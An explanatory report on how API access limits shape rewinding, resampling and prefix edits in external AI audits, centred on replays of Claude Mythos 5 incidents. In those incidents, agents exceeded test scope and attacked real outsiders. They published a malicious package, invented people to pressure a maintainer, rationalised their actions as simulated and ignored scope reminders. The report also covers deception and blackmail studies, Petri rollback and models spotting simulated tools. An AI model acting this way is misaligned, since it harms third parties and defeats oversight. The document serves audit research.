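# How access limits constrain rewinding and resampling in external AI audits

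## How rewinding and resampling work, and what they let an auditor claim

An external audit of an AI model is a test of the model by a person or body outside the company that developed it, with a report at the end. Most such audits now concern large language models, programs that continue a text and that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks in a chat. An auditor can return a conversation with such a model to an earlier point, which is called rewinding, and ask again with one thing changed or with nothing changed. Asking again from an unchanged point is called resampling. The auditor can repeat either operation as many times as the budget allows. The most capable models run on their developers' servers, and outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the developer's software accepts. An auditor can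 therefore rewind or resample only if the API permits it.

### How a program calls a chat model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the prefix "So long and thanks for", for which the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

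A chat is this same process with some formatting. The system instructions, the user's questions and the model's earlier answers are joined in order into a single text, which the model continues. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), only the context and the network's activations while it runs.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, sets out the mechanics. The interface is stateless by default, meaning that each request has to bring the whole conversation with it. The client, which is the program on the user's side, sends the full list of messages, receives one answer, adds that answer and the next question to the list, and sends everything again. The tenth question travels with the nine questions and nine answers before it. Nor does the list have to be a true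 record: Anthropic tells programmers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. (An option in beta lets the server hold the conversation instead, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

### Operations on the list of messages

Suppose an auditor gives a model the log of 40 software tests, 3 of which failed, and asks for a summary for the client. The model answers that all tests passed. The auditor asks whether it read the whole log, and the model answers yes. Rewinding and resampling can both be defined as changes to this list of four messages.

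Rewinding means cutting the conversation back to an earlier point and continuing from there. The auditor deletes the question about reading the log and the answer. The message list now ends at "All tests passed", and the next request will contain no sign that the deleted exchange took place.

A branch is one of several continuations from the same point, which usually differ in one chosen respect. For example, after "All tests passed", an auditor might ask in one branch whether the model read the whole log and in another how many tests failed.

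Resampling means drawing a new continuation from an unchanged prefix. The auditor sends the same log and request for a summary fifty times and counts the summaries that leave out the failures.

In a prefix edit, the auditor changes an earlier turn and keeps the later ones. For example, the auditor replaces "for the client" with "for the lead engineer", keeps "All tests passed" and the question about the log, and samples a new final answer.

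A prefill is text that the auditor writes as the start of the model's answer and the model then continues. For example, after the request for a summary, the auditor writes "Three tests failed, but", and the model completes the answer. Anthropic uses the word only for an assistant message that comes last in the message list. An invented answer earlier in the list is a prefix edit. The distinction matters because an interface can accept one and reject the other.

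```
Log (3 of 40 failed) + "Summarise this for the client"
|
+-- "All tests passed."                        first draw
|     +-- "Did you read the whole log?"
|     |       "Yes."                           original conversation
|     +-- "How many tests failed?"
|             "Three."                         rewind, then a new branch
|
+-- "37 passed and 3 failed."                  resample
|
+-- "Three tests failed, but ..."              prefill

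Log (3 of 40 failed) + "Summarise this for the lead engineer"
|
+-- "All tests passed."                        prefix edit: first turn
      +-- "Did you read the whole log?"        changed, later turns kept
              "Only the last page."
```

Each path from a root to a tip is one complete list of messages, and the model receives only one path at a time. The prefix edit changes the root, so it needs a second tree.

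### Four guarantees and the claims that rest on them

A human interview can't go back to an earlier point and branch from there. Once a detective has asked a witness whether the car was red, every later answer comes from someone who has heard the question. A question changes a language model's state too, but an auditor can remove the question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the causal order: the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores of the possible next tokens, and a selection rule picks one. A new question adds tokens, so it changes the state before the answer begins.

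How much that is worth depends on four guarantees. Each supports a different kind of statement in an audit report.

| Guarantee | What has to hold | Claim that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting point | Every branch begins from the same model, prefix and surroundings | A contradiction: branches give incompatible answers about one thing |
| Independent draws | No draw influences another | A rate: 12 summaries in 50 leave out the failures |
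| One change at a time | Two sets of branches differ only in what the auditor chose to vary | A cause: naming the client as the reader raises the rate |
| Repeatability by others | A second auditor can rebuild the starting point and draw again | A finding that someone else can check |

The claims also depend on one another. For instance, a causal claim is about the difference between two rates, so it also requires independent draws and a common starting point.

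Rates come first because a single transcript shows that a model can do something and very little about how often it does. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models into five situations where deception pays, among them a card game with face-down cards and a used-car sale with known defects. No prompt asked for deception, and the hidden facts of each situation settled mechanically whether an answer was deceptive. The same starting state produced honest runs and deceptive ones. The researchers then fixed a model's written reasoning up to its *k*-th sentence, drew *M* = 50 continuations from that point, and took the share that ended deceptively:

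p̂(k) = (number of deceptive continuations from sentence k) / M

With 50 independent draws, the standard error of such an estimate is at most √(0.25/50), or about 0.07, and the standard error of the difference between two estimates is at most about 0.1. So they counted only jumps of more than 0.3, roughly three standard errors, as moments of commitment. These figures assume that the draws are independent. If a server returned a stored copy of its first answer fifty times, the auditor would mistake one draw for fifty.

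The same experiment also lets an auditor make a causal claim about individual sentences, because neighbouring prefixes differ by only one sentence. In 58.2% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's deceptive runs, adding a single sentence raised the deception rate by more than 0.3. This happened in 16.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive runs, so in most of them the method found no single sentence with that large an effect.

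In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a prefix edit to trace a cause that the model's reasoning never mentioned. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and picked 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Then they removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and drew 100 continuations, repeating this for every possible cut. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they kept more sentences, so the hint had biased the reasoning a little at a time, and the kept sentences still carried that bias after the hint was removed.

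However, it is hard to change only one thing in a model's reasoning. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced when resampled from the same point had much larger effects, and reduced the rate to zero for some targets. A handwritten sentence introduces a new idea, but it is also text the model would probably not have written there, and the model often ignores or overwrites it. If a handwritten edit has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter. Models also tend to restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the team resampled until the idea stopped reappearing before measuring the effect of removing it.

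Contradictions between branches are the most tempting kind of evidence and need the most care. Asking follow-up questions in separate branches is easy to scale. *Telling FIBS* (2026) builds a dataset by appending such questions to fixed exchanges, some honest and some deceptive. The questions come from thirteen categories, including direct questions about truthfulness, questions about sources and probes of consistency. Another model wrote about half of them for the specific conversation. In the invented audit, the branch in which the model answers "Three" is useful because the prefix already contained the number of failures. The answer shows that the model could extract the number from the log, which is evidence against the excuse that the log was unreadable.

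The inference can fail completely when the prefix does not contain the fact. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only that it is done. Suppose an auditor runs the game many times at temperature zero up to the last question, then asks for the number with random sampling switched on. The answers may differ between runs, but the model's state was identical in every run until the final answer began, so no run can have held a number that the others did not. An auditor who compared two branches and concluded that the model had changed its number would be wrong, because the model had not settled on one. Luo and colleagues had branched a guessing game in a similar way and interpreted the drifting answers as a drift in the model's belief. Shkolnikov objects that each probe shows what the model favours after the question,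 which may not be what it held before.

Chance can also produce a contradiction about a fact that is in the prefix. A model that strongly favours the true answer will occasionally give the false one because the software drew an unlikely token. Shkolnikov would check for this by comparing the model's scores for the two answers. An auditor who cannot see scores has to sample each branch many times and compare rates, so a claim of contradiction also becomes statistical.

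A second auditor checking a finding should expect a rate that agrees with the first within sampling error, not the same words. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which suits this kind of check. The auditor states a presumption beforehand (say, that the model misreports fewer than 1% of test logs) and sets a threshold for rejecting it, which fixes how often the audit will raise a false alarm. Anyone with the prefix, the settings and the model can then rerun the test, though the model is the hardest of these to get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) stresses that replication needs sustained access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it.

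### What the interface shows

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. *Generating the Next Token*, an introductory text, gives an example in which a model continues "How are you? I am" with "fine" at probability 0.7, "good" at 0.2 and "bad" at 0.1. The natural logarithms are about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. An auditor who receives log-probabilities can get the 0.1 for "bad" from a single request, while one who sees only the sampled words needs about a hundred requests to estimate it with a standard error of three percentage points. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

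Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes before it answers and that the developer returns encrypted, summarised or not at all. Anthropic gives an example in which a model answers a multiple-choice question with the letter C and the user is billed for 32 output tokens. Unless the user has asked for a summary, the part of the response set aside for reasoning contains only a long string of characters called a signature. The answer depended on that reasoning, so the auditor is missing part of the text that led to it.

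*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its standard definition of black-box access from software testing, where it means that an auditor can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Rewinding, branching, resampling and editing visible turns require nothing more. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, partly because the auditor can attribute the results to the system itself and partly because it exposes no trade secrets. However, two auditors may both have black-box access while only one of them can read the model's reasoning or write the beginning of its answer.

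Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations. Casper and colleagues stress that there are many degrees of grey-box access.

White-box access lets an auditor see everything, including the weights, and train the model further. An auditor who runs the weights on a private machine controls the version, can write into any turn, and can cut the reasoning at any sentence. The deception and blackmail experiments above used models with public weights, and an auditor could not run them in that form through an ordinary account with a model that hides its reasoning. Casper and colleagues object more broadly to limiting audits to black-box access. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, that an auditor cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the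 outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Petri, an auditor that can roll back

Petri is an open-source tool that automates this kind of interrogation. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and reports that it has since handed Petri to the evaluation non-profit Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI lab. Petri uses three models: an auditor that plays the user, writes the system instructions and invents any tool results; a target, which is the model under test; and a judge that scores the transcript afterwards. The auditor works from a short written scenario called a seed. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* reports over 170 seeds.

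Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how rollback resets the target's conversation to an earlier checkpoint while the auditor model keeps everything it saw on the abandoned branch. In one seed, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target has no record of the earlier attempt. According to Meridian Labs' release notes, Petri caches answers separately for two rollback branches with identical input, so the second branch gets a fresh draw rather than a copy of the first answer.

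Rollback works well for finding behaviors, although auditor models had to be taught to use it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the technical report on the first version, says that early auditor models met a refusal by repeating the request in much the same way or pressing harder, until the developers rewrote their instructions to encourage earlier rollback. The results support only limited conclusions. The road-trip request removes the warning sign along with the pressure, so a helpful reply to it is weak evidence of whether the earlier caution was shallow. The seed also tells the auditor to roll back whenever the target declines, and a search that continues until the target complies cannot measure how often it would comply. Anthropic advises against reading much into the absolute scores and treats comparisons between models as the informative part.

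Causal claims require a stricter design, in which the auditor varies one factor while holding the others constant. The same report includes an example. Several models, acting as autonomous agents inside fictional companies, had leaked evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders, and Anthropic's researchers used this design to test four features of the scenario that might explain the leaks. The agent's degree of autonomy, the involvement of the company's leaders and the presence of real wrongdoing all had substantial effects, although some models still tried to blow the whistle on a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Ominous remarks such as "the FDA cannot find out" measurably affected only two models.

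Another experiment in the report combines a rewind with a prefill. The auditor model asked the target a true-or-false logic puzzle and rewrote the target's reasoning to support the opposite answer. It then rewound the conversation and asked again, with the altered reasoning prefilled in the target's response. On easier puzzles, the targets more often ignored the altered reasoning and gave their original answer. Petri now leaves prefill off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it.

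### Who the external auditors are

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Here, "external auditor" covers both, since neither controls the developer's interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access is often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion.

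Government institutes work under agreements with developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An agreement does not guarantee much time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

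Some non-profits have had more access than that. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for a pilot exercise that began in February 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A second exercise ran from August to October.

Academics mostly work from ordinary paid accounts and are limited to the features the public interface offers at the time. That access was once enough to repeat a developer's own audit, because Anthropic ran its first Petri comparison, of 14 models, over a public API. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest models in that comparison, but Anthropic has since retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms.

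## A case with deep access: replaying the Claude Mythos 5 transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, attacked real outsiders during two sets of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic investigated one set and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated the other. Both relied heavily on rewinding and resampling the recorded runs. Few external auditors get the access they had, so their results help show what auditors lose when they have less access.

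### The two incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model works as an agent that writes some reasoning, issues a command, reads the output and continues, sometimes for more than a thousand actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four incidents and seven runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the worst run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those machines to enter a security vendor's database. In its reasoning, the model described its surroundings as a simulation almost throughout.

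When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents in July, it took this reasoning more or less at face value and explained the attacks as a mistake about what was real. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own account. The transcript had not changed, but the company had since read it more closely, done some work on the model's internals, and used replay.

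The other incident happened at UK AISI, whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread over ten runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. This is a poor estimate of the rate because some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

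### Cutting the transcript and changing the evidence

To replay a run, Anthropic's researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action. They could then insert a message from a human, such as a question about whether the systems were real, and sample the model's answer. Or they could change the evidence just before the cut, let the model continue for one or more turns, and have another model grade whether it still took the harmful action. In replays of several turns, a Claude model simulated the output of each command, so nothing reached the internet.

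In one test, the researchers showed each command output from the Mythos 5 transcript, on its own, to a fresh instance of the same model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs real. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not raise the matter for the other 27%.

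The model could therefore recognise the evidence. But the two figures reflect more than a difference in context, because the researchers asked the fresh instances the question directly, while nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. Asking cannot explain the whole gap, since the fresh instances judged at most 21% of the outputs to be simulated.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, around action 70 of 1,881, about 88% of the sampled answers acknowledged that its actions might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. An auditor who could question the model only at the end of the run would have seen about 30% and missed the early admissions.

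The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In one comparison, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when they presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, up from 13% when they did not. When it conceded some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back.

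In the most informative experiment, the researchers returned to action 67, where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the preceding material to include signs of either a real system or a simulated one, such as genuine or fake certificate details. They then resampled five turns. The model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations without an edit and about 88% with signs of a real system. The model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations whichever version it read. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

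Reading the original transcript could not have established this. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence that changed what the model wrote about its target should also have made attacks rarer. The model's conduct did change in the extreme case, when the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

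Instructions had a strong effect that wore off quickly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns separated it from the point of resampling:

| Turns between the reminder and the resampled action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. But the turns after the reminder seem to come from the recorded run, in which nobody had given one, so the model was also reading a record in which it had apparently already ignored the instruction. That could also explain the result. Under either explanation, an auditor who tested the reminder only in the last position would overestimate how well it works in a long task.

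Anthropic could also look inside the model, using a tool that translates its activations into sentences. Of the 234 actions at which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool gave a "this is real" signal at 44. But the tool sometimes produces false sentences, and Anthropic regards the result as only weak evidence that the model's words did not match its internal state.

### The model that stood down once

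Another incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic has not named and considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down partway through the exercise. The model went looking for the machine and reached the public internet. It tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. At about action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. A reader of this transcript would reasonably report that the model made a bad mistake and corrected it.

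Anthropic resampled from the point of recognition, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, and the model stood down in 5.5% of the replays. When the researchers replayed the earlier stretch in which the model had considered whether the internet was real, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. A reader of the transcript alone could not tell that the mistake was typical of the model and the correction was unusual.

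A rate of 5.5% over ten actions does not settle how long the attack would have gone on. Suppose each further stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh chance of stopping. Over 200 more actions, the probability that it stopped at some point would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

However, if the same considerations determine the outcome of every stretch, a model that carries on once will probably carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

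Edits at the same point showed what the rare correction depended on. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stood down. When they prefilled the opening of its reasoning, it stood down every time if the opening called the situation real, never if it called the situation simulated, and 14% of the time if it was neutral. The neutral opening is the right baseline for the other two because adding any opening may slightly disturb the model.

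The researchers then changed the instructions to give the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Having this command would probably have prevented the incident, which is more useful for test builders to know than anything in the model's own account.

The cause was different again for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. Opus 4.7 had called the site real throughout its reasoning, and adding a registration record that confirmed this barely changed the rate of action against the site, which was 67% compared with 69% before. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were read-only. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore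 responded to evidence about permission, while nothing of comparable strength, short of an outright declaration, had stopped Mythos 5.

### Restarting from a summary

If an auditor edits the middle of a long transcript, hundreds of later turns may contradict the edit. The institute's team avoided most of this problem by using compaction, in which the software replaces an agent's history with a summary when the history grows too long for the model to take in. The model continues from that summary, so editing it changes nearly everything the model has of its own past.

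Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compacted the transcript into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. They wrote 16 edits to the summary, suggesting in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. An internal version of Petri simulated the command outputs, based on information in the original transcripts.

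For each model, they drew 25 continuations with no edits, 25 with two, 25 with four, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225. They chose the edits at random but excluded combinations in which edits contradicted each other.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its attack rate did not change, and with all 16 edits in place it continued the attack in 25 out of 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still continued in three out of 25. The individual rates are imprecise because the samples are small. At 95% confidence, 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, and three out of 25 with anything from about 3% to 31%. The difference between the two conditions is far too large to be due to chance.

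The meaning of "continued" is less clear here. The fully edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so the model was reading notes whose facts conflicted with the plan. The team also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. A model that follows its own written plan despite contrary facts is a serious problem for anyone running long tasks, but this is a narrower finding than a readiness to attack people it knows to be real. The result does agree with Anthropic's replays, in which evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote, while a flat statement changed its actions.

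The wording of the question affected the comparison between models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often carried on with the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained between what the models said and what they did for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the gap was slight at most for Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

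The team also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 fully edited runs. The model said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. To check whether new evidence could justify the change, the researchers had another model assess the command outputs. In 18 of the 25 runs the outputs pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and they pointed towards a link in only one. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted character, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid reason in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the task go on.

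Restarting from a summary can affect the results. The original summary called real people "personas", and the team replaced such words even in the condition that was otherwise unedited. All the branches therefore share a starting point, but it differs slightly from the one from which Mythos 5 attacked. Compaction can also change a model's answers. In Anthropic's series of questions, acknowledgement of real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40% just after the second compaction.

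Anthropic published its companion report on the same day as the institute's, October 23. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack on the open-source project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The institute, however, found that most models often carried on with the attack. The results probably differ because the institute restarted the models with the attack already under way in their notes, and a model that rarely begins an attack may still continue one that it appears to have begun.

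### The access behind the institute's results

The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the institute's agreements with developers are voluntary. For this investigation, the institute had access to the full reasoning of every model it analysed, from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran them all without cyber classifiers. A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic worked from unredacted transcripts, which the institute is sharing with METR for an independent review.

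When Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same replays with summarised instead of full reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue the task. They believe the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An auditor who received only summaries could easily have attributed the refusals to the model under test.

The institute lacked information about training. Its researchers suspect that training favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish a task, but they describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic was able to test a related idea by training two versions of Mythos 5 from a common checkpoint. The version given more exercises in accepting legitimate obstacles scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. Replay can identify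 what in the context triggers a behavior, but finding out how the model acquired that behavior requires this kind of training experiment.

### Simulated tools, inherited plans and automated graders

Both teams had to invent the command outputs in longer replays, which works only if the model under test does not notice. If the model writes "this is simulated" during a replay, it is correct, and any attack that follows is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, 89% of Astra's runs included reasoning that stated the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Mythos 5 considered the possibility in only 9% of its replays, so invented outputs probably do not explain its behavior.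 But the method will get harder to use if newer models keep getting better at detecting invented outputs. Single-turn replays avoid the problem because the model acts before it needs any new output.

Anthropic warns that misbehaviour in a replay may partly continue misbehaviour from earlier in the transcript, and that a transcript recorded from one model is an unreliable guide to how another would have acted in its place. Both teams therefore also built new scenarios. In Anthropic's, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In the institute's, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both, but the teams used different scenarios and definitions of harm, and their results for the other two models differ so much that neither set can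 serve as a general rate.

Automated grading adds uncertainty because language models did most of the classifying in both investigations. For action 67, for example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations in the experiment with edited evidence. In a comparison of several models from the same point, it went ahead on the next turn in about 77%. The two experiments presumably counted different things. As with its Petri scores, Anthropic trusts differences more than absolute rates, and the effects of the scope reminder and the edited evidence are both differences between conditions.

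### What an auditor on an ordinary account could repeat

An academic with a paid account could not query Mythos 5, because Anthropic offers it by invitation only, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The materials are easier to get, since Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident and the institute has published its summary with the edits marked and sensitive details replaced.

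Replaying the transcripts on one of Anthropic's other models would trigger its cyber classifiers. When Anthropic tested the classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on transcripts from three of its incidents, they all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, and a single flag is enough to end a session. The table therefore lists steps that an outsider could try on a publicly available model, using a recorded task that does not involve hacking.

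| Step in the two investigations | On an ordinary account |
|---|---|
| Show each command output alone to a fresh instance | Yes |
| Cut the transcript and ask a question | Yes, but without the original hidden reasoning in the prefix |
| Edit an output or insert a reminder, then resample | Yes, with the same gap |
| Restart from an edited summary | Yes, since the summary is ordinary text |
| Invent command outputs and grade the results | Yes, with Petri or similar software |
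| Write the opening of the model's reasoning | No, where the developer blocks it |
| Count what the full reasoning mentions | No |
| Switch off the safety classifiers | No |
| Examine activations or compare training runs | No |

The auditor could therefore have found that evidence of realism leaves the action rate unchanged, but not that it makes the model's reasoning mention a real target far more often. Without the second finding, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model overlooked the evidence or noticed it and went ahead. The auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic tried that too, pooling replays from actions 58 and 67. Evidence of realism raised the share of answers acknowledging a real-world effect from 10% to 17%, with overlapping error bars.

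## Checking that repeated draws come from the same model

The UK institute compared replays from edited and unedited summaries, and the comparison only makes sense if one unchanged model produced all of them. An auditor who works through a developer's API has to check this. Two identical requests can give different answers for three reasons:

- The software draws tokens at random, as intended.
- Rounding errors in the arithmetic vary with how busy the server is, which makes the serving nondeterministic.
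- The model or one of its settings has changed.

Resampling depends on the random draws and tolerates rounding errors fairly well. The serious problem is a model that changes between draws, because the branches no longer share a starting point.

If an auditor sends the same request twice at temperature zero and gets different texts, the model hasn't necessarily changed. That setting switches off the random draws, but rounding errors alone can still make the texts differ.

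### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers keep a fixed number of digits for each value and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The exact sum is 101.2.

```
One after another:   100 + 0.4 -> 100    100 + 0.4 -> 100    100 + 0.4 -> 100
In two pairs:        100 + 0.4 -> 100    0.4 + 0.4 -> 0.8    100 + 0.8 -> 101
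```

A language model computes each token's score from many much longer sums of this kind. Servers process requests in batches to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy, and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a four-number sum like the one above. When a request is alone, the software splits its sum between two processing units so that neither is idle, then combines the partial results. When four requests arrive together, each unit takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers in sequence. In this example, the same request's sum would be 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

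The errors in a real model are usually too small to matter, unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same text, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, the two answers therefore diverged at this token.

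Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that the same request can get different answers because the batch size changes. Batch size depends on other users' requests, which a single user can't control. Given the same full set of requests, a typical server will return the same answers. The paper rejects the earlier explanation, held by many engineers, that answers vary because processors' results are added in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

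To measure the effect, the lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### The price of exact repeatability

The lab then switched to GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some tuning. The serving program SGLang soon added a deterministic mode built on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

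These routines slow down every request in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that had to be deterministic forced the whole batch onto the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why providers have largely limited deterministic serving to debugging and verification.

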